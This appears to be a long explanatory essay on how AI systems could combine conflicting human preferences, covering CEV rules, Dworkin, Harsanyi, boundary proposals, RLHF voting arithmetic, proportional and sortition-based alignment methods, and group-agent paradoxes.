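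He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. A man might want to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind. If an AI serving him let them all die, that wouldn't show it had misunderstood him. Dave's case makes the point better, because the comparison with cells exaggerates the gap between a group and its members. Cells have no wishes, while a group's will is built only from its members' wishes.

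### Testing Cederborg's rule

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a rule that would meet the condition. Under this rule, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule protects everyone else whose preferences the AI combines.

On any ordinary reading, this prevents the fanatics' delegates in parliamentary CEV from winning concessions by threatening to vote for torture. The fanatics' wish to torture heretics isn't concern for the heretics' well-being, and few heretics would approve of counting it.

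Children are a harder case. Suppose a father wants his six-year-old son to have an operation and the boy refuses. The father's wish counts, as it should, because it comes from concern for the boy's well-being. But strangers' concern counts too. If ten thousand of them sincerely believe that the boy would be better off in their religion, their wishes could easily outweigh his father's. The boy's approval can't settle the matter, because he is too young to judge now and will probably grow up to approve of whichever upbringing he had. The rule therefore needs an account of who may speak for a child.

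People can also make conflicting claims on the same thing. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg considers people who care deeply about how an AI treats a historical monument. Although they can't all control what happens to it, they can all influence which preferences about themselves the AI adopts, so the condition is consistent. Another rule is needed to determine what happens to the monument, and some people may dislike the result so much that they would rather the AI did not exist.

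The monument example raises the question of when a preference is "about" someone. Suppose the 60 want a road whose route happens to run through Steve's kitchen. If a preference is about Steve only when its content includes him, the rule doesn't protect him, because their preference is about traffic. If every preference that affects him counts, he and everyone else can veto almost every road. A workable rule would have to list what belongs to Steve, such as his body and his home, and that requires first deciding the boundaries of his personal sphere.

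The rule also leaves a gap for people who don't yet exist, because it protects only those whose preferences the AI combines. A fanatic might want the AI to create new heretics and punish them, and those heretics would have no approval to withhold. The rule would exclude this preference if he wanted it in order to distress Steve, since it would then be about Steve, but the rule as stated would allow it if he wanted it for its own sake.

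Ruth's neighbours worry about fires out of sincere concern for her, so their wishes count whether she approves or not, and under majority rule she still loses by 90 votes to 1. The prude's wish to protect the lewd man from a novel would count for the same reason. A religious persecutor might even claim that pain in this life would save Steve from worse in the next. An AI that knew the facts could perhaps dismiss this claim as false, but it couldn't dismiss the neighbours' worry that way, because they may well be right about the fires.

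Dropping the first half of the rule would help Ruth, because the AI would then ignore any preference about her unless she approved of counting it. But it would also ignore a family's wishes for a baby or an unconscious relative, who can't approve. A better fix is probably to require approval from people able to give it and to count others' concern only for people who aren't, much as medical law does. Designers would then have to say who is able to decide. They would also have to say whether an actual refusal is enough to exclude a preference, because "would approve" is a prediction, and a prediction about an idealised Ruth could again overrule what the real Ruth says.

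### Discounting preferences about other people

Some philosophers wanted to exclude certain preferences about others long before anyone proposed CEV. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have. He thought that counting external preferences undermines equality. If people who never swim vote for a pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and again from her admirers'. Swimmers could also lose the pool because non-swimmers despise them and vote against it.

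Harsanyi took a narrower view in a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour. He excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarian ethics on goodwill towards others, and thought that goodwill towards one person could not oblige us to help that person hurt someone else.

| Which preferences about Ruth count | Neighbours who kindly want her to have an assistant | A fanatic who thinks it his duty to make her suffer | Majority vote on her house |
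|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Count | Counts | She loses, 90 to 1 |
| All but antisocial ones (Harsanyi) | Count | Unclear | She loses, 90 to 1 |
| Concern, or with her approval (Cederborg) | Count | Does not count | She loses, 90 to 1 |
| Only those she approves of counting | Do not count | Does not count | She wins, 1 to 0 |
| None except her own (Dworkin) | Do not count | Does not count | She wins, 1 to 0 |

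It is unclear whether Harsanyi's test excludes the fanatic's preference, because the test depends on motive and a man who punishes from duty may feel no malice. Dworkin's test avoids this problem and also protects Ruth from other people's well-meant preferences about her life. But it excludes many preferences that seem worth counting, such as a mother's dearest wish that her child recover, or a rich man's wish that his taxes feed the poor. It also excludes people's concern for animals and future generations, who can't vote and could affect the result only through that concern.

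The test also doesn't guarantee Ruth the final decision. If three neighbours live so close that a fire in her house could spread to theirs, their wish for an assistant is partly personal, so it counts and she loses by three votes to one. Perhaps she should sometimes lose to people she puts in danger, but a vote among four people isn't a good way to determine when.

Dworkin doubted that a political process could separate personal from external preferences, because the two are often mixed. Someone may want to live on a street where everyone has an assistant, which is a preference about both their own life and their neighbours' lives. Dworkin therefore relied on rights, which take a decision away from the majority when external preferences are likely to influence it. An AI system that could identify people's motives might separate the two better than an election, but people would have to let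 it inspect their reasons and trust its judgments.

### Boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposes starting from the boundaries between people instead of their preferences. *agent membranes and causal distance* quotes him as treating boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". One possible mathematical model of a boundary is the Markov blanket, a layer of variables between a person and her surroundings. Once we know the state of that layer, knowing more about the surroundings doesn't help us predict what is inside it. The layer would include her senses, through which the world affects her, and her actions, through which she affects the world.

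Safety would then mean that the AI never crosses the layer except through its normal channels. In a discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, one participant explains that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a person's boundary, but a sound loud enough to injure her does, as do some unnaturally powerful stimuli. This rules out kind interference as well as hostile interference, which would suit Ruth. The same participant accepts that boundaries alone aren't enough and that an AI would also need some positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere habitable. People will disagree about how much to supply and to whom, so some aggregation of preferences is still necessary.

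It is also hard to say where a boundary runs. If Ruth's boundary is her skin, an AI could encase her house in concrete without crossing it. If it includes the house, she still depends on food that belongs to a farmer. An AI could also hurt someone while fully respecting their boundary. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* describes an AI that creates minds Steve would care about and hurts them without telling him, which changes nothing he experiences or does. Designers could forbid this trick, but Cederborg doubts they could anticipate every other. He would extend Steve's boundary to include the point at which the AI adopts preferences about him, which is the influence condition again.

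Cederborg also objects to Critch's suggestion that boundaries might provide a fallback that everyone would accept if negotiations failed. No fallback can have everybody's consent, because two people who each regard the other as a heretic, and each think it immoral to let heretics go unpunished, won't accept the same one. But no constitution has had everybody's consent either, and he says that any design fit for the rest of us must disappoint such people. A boundary that protects Ruth doesn't need the agreement of those who want to cross it.

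### A world for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes the most complete separation of people. A superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe that follows her preferences alone, so it would never have to combine incompatible preferences. The 60 and the 40 could each have the road they wanted, and Ruth could live in a town where nobody had ever built an assistant.

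Many of the things people want involve other real people. Ruth may want to live near her sister, who might prefer a universe with assistants in it. They could share a universe if both agreed, but they would then need a rule for settling their differences. A simulated sister who liked Ruth's arrangements could keep her company, but Ruth would still be without her actual sister. If the simulation had feelings, it would also need protection from Ruth, since without such protection a cruel man could fill his universe with victims. The prude would still be unhappy about what the lewd man read in his own universe, so the arrangement works by ignoring preferences about other people's universes, much as Dworkin ignored external preferences.

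All the universes would run on the same computers, and people would still have to decide together how much computing power each universe received, what no one could do even in private, and whether children could leave their parents' universe. Whoever controlled the computers would dominate everyone living in the universes.

Separation can be less extreme. A commenter on *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* would prefer "the loosest, smallest libertarian world government that prevents catastrophe", with today's nation-states making their own laws beneath it. People could keep their families, their neighbours and a shared physical world, and those able to move could have some choice of laws. But a small world government wouldn't make the governments below it any less coercive. If Ruth's town still decided about assistants by majority vote, she would need a right to refuse one, or another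 town that would accept her.

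## How current AI systems handle disagreement

Companies usually train one chatbot model for everyone with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). How the model treats minority preferences then depends largely on technical choices that few people would recognise as voting rules.

### From 60 per cent of the votes to nearly every answer

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A depends on the gap between the two rewards:

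P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

To match the 60 per cent, the gap has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A nearly unanimous preference would have produced a much larger gap, so the disagreement is still visible at this point.

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. According to a survey by Halpern and colleagues, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the optimisation. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to the power s.

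| Strength of optimisation (s) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Only s = 1 gives the 40 annotators their share of the answers, and developers have no particular reason to choose it, since they are trying to raise the reward. Without a penalty, the model always answers A, and it would do the same if the annotators had split 51 to 49. A tiny shift of opinion around the halfway mark would then completely reverse the model's behaviour, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*.

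Many developers discard the minority's votes before training the reward model. When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, these developers keep only the majority's choice as the label, so the reward model learns from data in which the annotators seem unanimous. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

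The developers collect the judgments of the 40, and the result would change if enough people changed their minds. The 40 are therefore represented in the first two senses, but they don't get a share of the outcome.

### The link to Borda counting

If the developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another candidate answer drawn at random. With three or more answers, the top-ranked answer may not be the majority's favourite. The ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics say rewards blandness.

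This scoring can also help a minority by accident. Suppose the candidates include B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60 rank the answers A, B, B′, and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of the votes against each of the others, so its score is 60 per cent. Answer B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against B′, which averages to 70 per cent. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. Without the paraphrase, A would have had the highest reward.

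This matters because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer, so near-copies share their weight. As in Bob's case, the developers must still decide how to measure similarity.

Real reward models also can't score each answer independently. They score all answers on the same features, such as length or tone, and training has to find one set of weights that fits every comparison reasonably well. The survey reports a proof that, as a result, a reward model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

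### What one comparison leaves out

An annotator who picks answer A over answer B doesn't say how much she cares about the difference. Researchers measure the possible loss as "distortion", the best average utility that any model could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Known bounds on distortion depend on η, a measure of how reliably annotators pick the answer they like better, with each person's utilities scaled between 0 and 1. Greater reliability makes the problem worse, because people with a slight preference then more often pick the same answer as people with a strong one, and the votes contain less information about how much anyone cares.

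For large η, RLHF without a penalty has a distortion between about η and some multiple of η². No method that takes a single comparison from each annotator can guarantee less than about η/2, and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves that bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority comparison. If the library, the park and the pool form a cycle in majority comparisons, NLHF picks each a third of the time. It has the best guarantee for total welfare, but when 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, it always picks A and gives the minority no share.

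If each person compares only one pair of answers, developers can't distinguish a population that hardly cares which is chosen from one split into two equal and bitterly opposed halves, because each answer gets half the votes in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then aim for their preferred balance between total welfare and equality.

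### Estimating how many people hold each view

Kim and colleagues propose a proportional method that needs only anonymous comparisons. It works in three steps:

- For each answer, find the rival against which it does worst, and note the share of annotators who still prefer the answer.
- Treat that share as an upper limit on how many people have the answer as their favourite, since anyone who did would prefer it to every rival.
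- Give each answer with a probability proportional to its limit.

With two answers, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Adding B′, the clumsy paraphrase of B, does not change these percentages, because everyone prefers B to B′ and the limit for B′ is zero.

The method is less exact when there is a compromise answer. Suppose the 60 rank three answers A, C, B and the 40 rank them B, C, A. The limits are 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent each for B and C, so the model gives A 43 per cent of the time and each of the others 29 per cent. The 40 get less than their share, and C gets as much as B though it is nobody's favourite. The vote on every pair would be the same in a population where 40 people rank the answers A, B, C, another 20 rank them A, C, B, and the last 40 rank them C, B, A. There, C is the minority's favourite and B is nobody's. Since the comparisons can't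 distinguish these populations, the method has to give some probability to both B and C.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four conditions. The first two are standard. Moving an answer up someone's ranking never makes the model less likely to give it, and if everybody prefers one answer to another, the model favours the first. The third, population-proportional alignment, requires the model to give each answer at a rate no lower than some positive fraction of its supporters' share. The fourth limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't get the model to give the group's favourite answer at a rate above (w + 1)/2, so the limit for a group of 40 per cent is 70 per cent. RLHF and NLHF fail the last two conditions. No method can meet both the third condition and the Condorcet criterion, so Kim and colleagues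 add a setting that lets developers trade one against the other.

A test of the new method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. Proportionality was measured as the lowest ratio, across all the films, of how often the system recommended a film to the share of people whose favourite it was. The new method scored 0.49, while RLHF and NLHF both scored 0. However, its recommendations were less popular than RLHF's, winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, compared with about 78 per cent for RLHF.

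Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of RLHF that does not train a separate reward model.

| Test | Win rate against the original model (proportional / DPO) | Proportionality (proportional / DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours, 1,000 simulated people | 62% / 86% | 0.09 / 0.00 |
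| Level of expertise in answers | 76% / 77% | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Style of answers | 84% / 85% | 0.50 / 0.38 |

These results are weaker than those of the film test. Even with the new method, at least one colour got less than a tenth of its supporters' share. In the tests of expertise and style, another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, so these tests involved no human disagreement.

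Population-proportional alignment gives people a fair share of the outcome, the third sense of representation, but it does so by lottery, which is a poor way to answer private questions. If each of the 100 people asks once, about 52 get the answer they prefer, compared with 60 if the model always gives A and all 100 if it adapts to the user.

### A small set of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several, each used to train its own version of the language model. A set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a reward model that favors A with a weight of 0.6 and another that favors B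 with a weight of 0.4 would match that split.

The set can be small because the number of models it needs depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of people. That number grows roughly as one divided by the permitted average squared error. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. They train the first reward model on the actual split of votes instead of the majority's choice. They then train a second model on the remaining errors, readjust the weights of both, and continue in the same way.

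They tested this on four public datasets, using up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. The datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 ratings per comparison, though in one of them the ratings came from other models. On new prompts, two to four reward models matched the split of votes better than any single reward model that only picks a winner could, and the gains levelled off at about six. A single model of that kind has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 question, because it has to predict either 100 or 0 per cent. It is a weak baseline, since one Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60 per cent for such a pair. A set of reward models has an advantage later, when developers optimise against the scores, because each version of the language model can follow one point of view, whereas a single reward model would move it towards the majority's.

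The researchers also prove that developers can remove "outlier" reward models, which disagree with the population far more often than the best possible one, without losing much accuracy. This might exclude malicious views, but it could also exclude small minorities. Suppose two groups disagree about everything, the set of reward models is perfectly calibrated, and developers remove any model that disagrees with people more than nine times as often as the best one. A minority of 40 per cent would still be represented in the set, but one below 10 per cent would not.

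How developers use such a set determines which sense of representation it serves. If they draw one version at random for each question, minorities get a share of the answers. If the system shows several answers side by side, a reader can see a minority's view without depending on a random draw. If users choose the version they want, they gain some control over their own affairs. Halpern and colleagues also discuss reward models fitted to each individual, which go further in this direction but may reinforce what a person already believes.

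Ranking compression deals with the theory behind choosing a small set. Given the rankings of n people, it looks for k rankings that represent them. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, propose three guarantees. If the 100 people are to have five representative rankings, each stands for 20 people, and the guarantees require the following:

- Positional proportionality: if at least 40 people put an option in their top three, at least two of the five rankings must do so too, and likewise for other numbers and positions.
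- Pairwise proportionality: if at least 40 people prefer one option to another, so must at least two of the five rankings.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least 40 people have the same three options in their top three places, in whatever order, those options must fill the top three places in at least two of the five rankings.

If the 60 all share one ranking and the 40 share another, keeping three copies of the first and two of the second satisfies all three guarantees. With more varied opinions, the first and third guarantees are always possible, and a computer can find suitable rankings quickly. But whenever there are at least two representative rankings and at least two more people than rankings, some sets of opinions make the second impossible. Such failures may be rare. The constructed example with four people and two rankings needs 24 options, and an exhaustive search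 found no failure with seven or fewer. If everyone's preferences fit along a single line, as in Black's result on majority voting, all three guarantees can hold together.

Like the pairwise calibrated sets, this approach is meant to provide a fair share, but so far it is only a theory, and nobody has shown how to turn the chosen rankings into working reward models. Some of the rankings might not belong to any actual person, because requiring them to come from real people can make all three guarantees impossible. Ruth's wish about her house is safe only if there are as many rankings as people.

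### Choosing whose feedback to use

All these methods take the annotators as given. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, instead choose them by sortition, meaning by lot, as many citizens' assemblies do. The lottery must meet quotas for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. Among the lotteries that meet these quotas, the researchers use the one that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

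The researchers used 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset that records people's judgments of chatbot answers along with facts about the raters. One version of their method, the Hard Panel, trained only on the judgments of a 145-person panel that roughly matched the US adult population. The other, the Soft Panel, used everyone's judgments but weighted each rater by their chance of being selected for such a panel. Both versions also prevent people from gaining more influence by supplying more comparisons, as Tay's most talkative users did.

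The researchers compared the Hard Panel and Soft Panel versions with versions trained on all raters equally and on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM already labelled as representative of the United States. They trained Llama models of three sizes and asked each 3,000 questions based on 75 rules that an earlier panel of Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times by how well they followed the rules. For the largest model, the Hard Panel version beat the version trained on everyone 61.8 per cent of the time and the version trained on PRISM's subset 57.6 per cent. The Soft Panel version beat the one trained on everyone only 52.0 per cent of the time.

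The gap between the two panels is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery might draw. If better representation alone explained the improvement, the two should have done about equally well. The experiment used only one Hard Panel, so a lucky draw may have helped it. Training repeatedly on a smaller dataset also changed the model more, although the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training to account for this. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and an AI judge stood in for the public throughout.

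Sortition improves representation in the first two senses by correcting who is counted and how much influence each group has. It doesn't provide a fair share, because if a panel with the correct proportions splits 60 to 40, ordinary training still pushes the model towards the majority's preference.

### Effects on each person's welfare

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* starts from the consequences for each person. It assumes people judge options by adding up weighted features, and it describes an algorithm by its "impact", the average change it makes to each feature compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature.

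Suppose a system for allocating kidneys chooses patients who, on average, have waited one year longer than randomly chosen patients but will gain two fewer years of life. Someone who gives waiting time a weight of 1 and years gained a weight of 0.25 would score the system at 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Someone who gives both a weight of 0.5 would score it at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The average score is 0, which doesn't show that the first person is better off than under random choice and the second is worse off.

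The study's main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex set and that each impact not on the boundary corresponds to exactly one model within the range of features the system's decisions involve. Designers can therefore choose a distribution of welfare first and then find the model that produces it. For example, a single model can reproduce the average effect of letting a randomly chosen person decide, without a lottery. If the 60 and the 40 want exactly opposite things, the 60 then get 20 per cent of the most they could gain over random choice, and the 40 lose 20 per cent of the most they could lose. Maximising total welfare with equal weights and equally strong preferences would have given the 60 their largest possible gain and the 40 their largest possible loss.

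Letting a randomly chosen person decide, as in the draw for the road, gives nobody a reason to lie. A separate majority vote on each question also gives nobody a reason to lie, but the 40 would lose every time.

The study illustrates these rules, and the limits on harm mentioned earlier, with real people's preferences in four areas: kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, chatbot answers, and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway tram from one group of people to another. The tests concern the third sense of representation, a fair share, and are useful for showing who gains and who loses under each rule. But a person's "welfare" here depends on whether the system makes the choices that person thinks it should. A stranger with strong opinions about kidney allocation therefore counts on the same terms as a patient who needs a kidney, even though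 the stranger's preference is the kind of external preference that Dworkin wanted to exclude.

### Systems that write statements for a group

Some systems summarise a group's opinions in words instead of scores. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the methods above.

Researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024. People in the United Kingdom, working in small groups, wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these rankings to choose a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together. The successful statements included dissenters'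 points while respecting the majority's position.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) aimed to produce several statements instead of one. It used a language model to write them and to predict how much each person would agree with them, then chose a list designed to give every large enough group a statement it supports, in the spirit of justified representation. In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that a list of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". A list suits lasting disagreement better than a single statement does, because 60 people on one side and 40 on the other can each recognise their own view in it. With five statements for 100 people, though, a group needs about 20 members to be guaranteed one it supports.

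In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of rules for training a chatbot. The 75 rules in the sortition experiment came from this project. According to Sana and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. That is about 38 votes per person and 34 per statement. If 5 per cent of participants held some view, a statement expressing it would have had, on average, fewer than two supporters among its 34 voters, so a small minority's view could easily be mistaken for noise.

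The organisers also kept rules with broad agreement and left out those that divided people. Like Yudkowsky's proposal to act only where people's wishes cohere, this approach leaves the divisive questions to be settled some other way. The chatbot still has to respond when a user raises one, and its response will depend on its other training.

A summary can win high average approval while leaving out minority opinions. Suppose a statement omits the minority's main objection, and 60 people in the majority rate it 9 out of 10 while 40 in the minority rate it 5, for an average of 7.4. A system that chose by average approval would prefer this statement to a fairer version that everyone rated 7. In a proper audit, auditors would ask the dissenters whether the summary still included their points in a form they recognised, and check whether they had been persuaded or had merely stopped objecting.

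### Approving answers and controlling decisions

These experiments test whether people, or a model standing in for them, agree with a system's output. They can't show that anyone controls the decisions behind it. Bachmann and colleagues separate alignment from collective control for this reason. They list decisions made before anyone gives feedback on answers, such as whether to build a system for a given purpose, what data to collect, which kind of model to use and what to train it to do. A small number of people usually make these decisions. They could give the 40 exactly 40 per cent of the chatbot's answers and still make all of these decisions themselves.

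Bachmann and colleagues think the public should sometimes be able to decide against using AI for a particular purpose, but people can't do this by giving feedback on an AI's answers. If a company showed Ruth two greetings for a household assistant and asked which was better, she could pick the politer one, but she couldn't say that she didn't want an assistant in her house.

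## Merging people into one mind or one agent

A person who rates a chatbot's answers remains separate from the other raters, whatever developers do with her ratings, but people who merged might not remain separate. "Merging" can mean three different things, and the people disappear only in the most extreme form of one of them.

In a federation, the members stay distinct and hand some decisions to a common body. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the United States as an example in *Coalitional agency*. The states formed it as a coalition, and it has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since. Each member still has its own wishes and affairs, so all four senses of representation apply. But if the members are states, a deal that is fair to them may not be fair to the people who live in them. For example, Ruth's state could get its full share of federal decisions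 while her town put an assistant in her house.

A group agent is a collective that forms beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. *Collective Wisdom* points out that a random crowd of pedestrians isn't a group agent, because it has no way of forming a collective judgment. A court or an expert panel can form one, for example through a vote or an agreed form of discussion. The members of a group agent still exist and can be represented, but the group may hold views that they don't.

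In a hivemind, technology links people's brains into one mind. If the boundaries between people only weaken, there are still individuals to represent, though it may be hard to tell which wishes belong to whom. If the boundaries vanish, only the hivemind is left to represent.

### A group with views of its own

Suppose a town council of three will put an assistant in every house if, and only if, two things are true: assistants save lives (p), and the town can afford them (q). The members vote as follows:

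| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member of a group is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and denies that both are true. Legal scholars first noticed this in courts. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, but most may also find him not liable.

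However the council votes, it has to reject something that most of its members believe. If it votes on p and q and draws the conclusion from the results, it buys the assistants, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it votes on the conclusion alone, it buys nothing, but to be consistent it must then deny p or deny q, and a majority accepts each of them.

A group that acts as one agent may even have to reject something that all its members believe. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine three worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each of these points, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the separate points, each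 point passes and they give up the pay rise.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that accepts any combination of consistent views from the members, counts all members equally and treats every proposition in the same way. If the group has to judge p, q and "p and q", no such procedure always produces complete and consistent judgments.

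The council shows why this holds for three members. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". A procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can consider only how many members support each statement, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not both" commits the group to both p and q, which it has also rejected.

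A group could avoid the problem by declining to judge some questions, but this is often impossible for a group that has to act. A group's past decisions also limit its later ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by a majority vote. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, it can't simply follow that day's majority unless it is willing to revise an earlier promise. A group that wants others to rely on its promises therefore needs a view that doesn't change with every vote.

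An AI system that acted on people's pooled beliefs would face the same choice. If it reasoned from premises that most people accepted, it could at least give the people it overruled a reason for each step. But somebody has to choose the premises. If the council had asked only whether assistants would be good for the town, the answer might have been no. The council also never asks whether Ruth wants an assistant, whichever procedure it uses.

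### Weights that follow predictions

The council reached a single view of the facts. A system could instead use each person's own beliefs to judge what would be good for them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a machine should do this for two people who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He looks for efficient (Pareto-optimal) policies. A policy is efficient if, whenever one person expects to do better under an alternative, the other expects to do worse under it.

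Critch proved that an efficient machine must behave as if it gave each person a starting weight, w, and then always chose the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she expects from the action under those beliefs. The second person's terms are defined the same way. Suppose both start with a weight of 0.5, and the first person's beliefs gave what happened a probability of 0.9, while the second person's gave it 0.3. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after dividing each by the total, 0.6. People use the same arithmetic to update beliefs on evidence, but here it changes how much each person's wishes count.

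*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains the shift in weights as the settling of a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Splitting it gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. A robot that kept their weights fixed could not offer them this deal. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their weights would stay fixed, and the rule would be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

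The shift is arguably fair, because both people knowingly accepted it in advance and each would have expected less from a machine that ignored their disagreement. But they both expect to gain only because at least one of them is mistaken. Whatever the colour of the cake, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when they could have had 20 each. If their utilities are comparable, the bet lowers the total from 40 to 30.

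The shift in weight grows if the same gap in predictions recurs. The ratio between the weights triples with each observation, so after five the second person has about 0.4 per cent of the weight. A minority can also end up with most of the weight. If the 60 and the 40 start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the 40 gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens while the 60 gave it 0.3, the 40 end up with two-thirds of the weight. How much people lose when their weight falls depends on everyone's utilities. If two people with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 share a fund, and every pound is worth the same to whoever gets it, the first person gets all of it. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, they get 75 and 25 per cent.

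Equal representation at the start therefore isn't enough for people who expect to be represented later on. Predicting badly may make someone a poor adviser, but it doesn't weaken her claim to run her own life. If Ruth thought house fires would be rare and they turn out to be common, an efficient system may give less weight to her wish for a house without an assistant, even if that wish had nothing to do with fires. People with little education might lose influence faster than others, and they would also be less likely to understand the bargain when they accepted it.

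Efficiency is a weak standard in other ways. As Critch notes, a machine that served one person and completely ignored the other would be efficient. People might also misreport their beliefs to gain more weight in the machine's decisions. One remedy is to keep some matters, such as a person's home, out of the bet. This would rule out some deals that everybody expected to gain from, but it would prevent a person from losing her home through a bad forecast.

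### Coalitions that members have reason to keep

Someone whose preferences have lost most of their weight in the joint decision has little reason to keep the agreement. Critch and Russell say that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled, and Ngo treats this problem as central. If two people merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, one of them may get nothing, as the 40 did with the fund. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would then want to leave.

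Ngo prefers procedures in which each member does best by taking part honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Another such procedure puts each member in sole charge of one kind of decision. This would give Ruth control of her house for the practical reason that she might otherwise not join or stay.

Two rational parties who can foresee the decisions ahead and trust each other to report their wishes truthfully should merge into a single maximiser on terms they have bargained over, because for any inefficient arrangement there is another that both would prefer. People who can do neither have a good reason to keep some control for themselves.

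*Coalitional agency* is mainly about goals inside one mind. Ngo treats these goals as members of a coalition and extends the idea to companies and countries. He describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves. He suggests that, without an outside enforcer, an agent might keep its predecessors' promises because it wants its successors to keep its own. He also expects the promises to be easy to keep, since an agent that has become cleverer and richer has ample means to do what a weaker one asked for.

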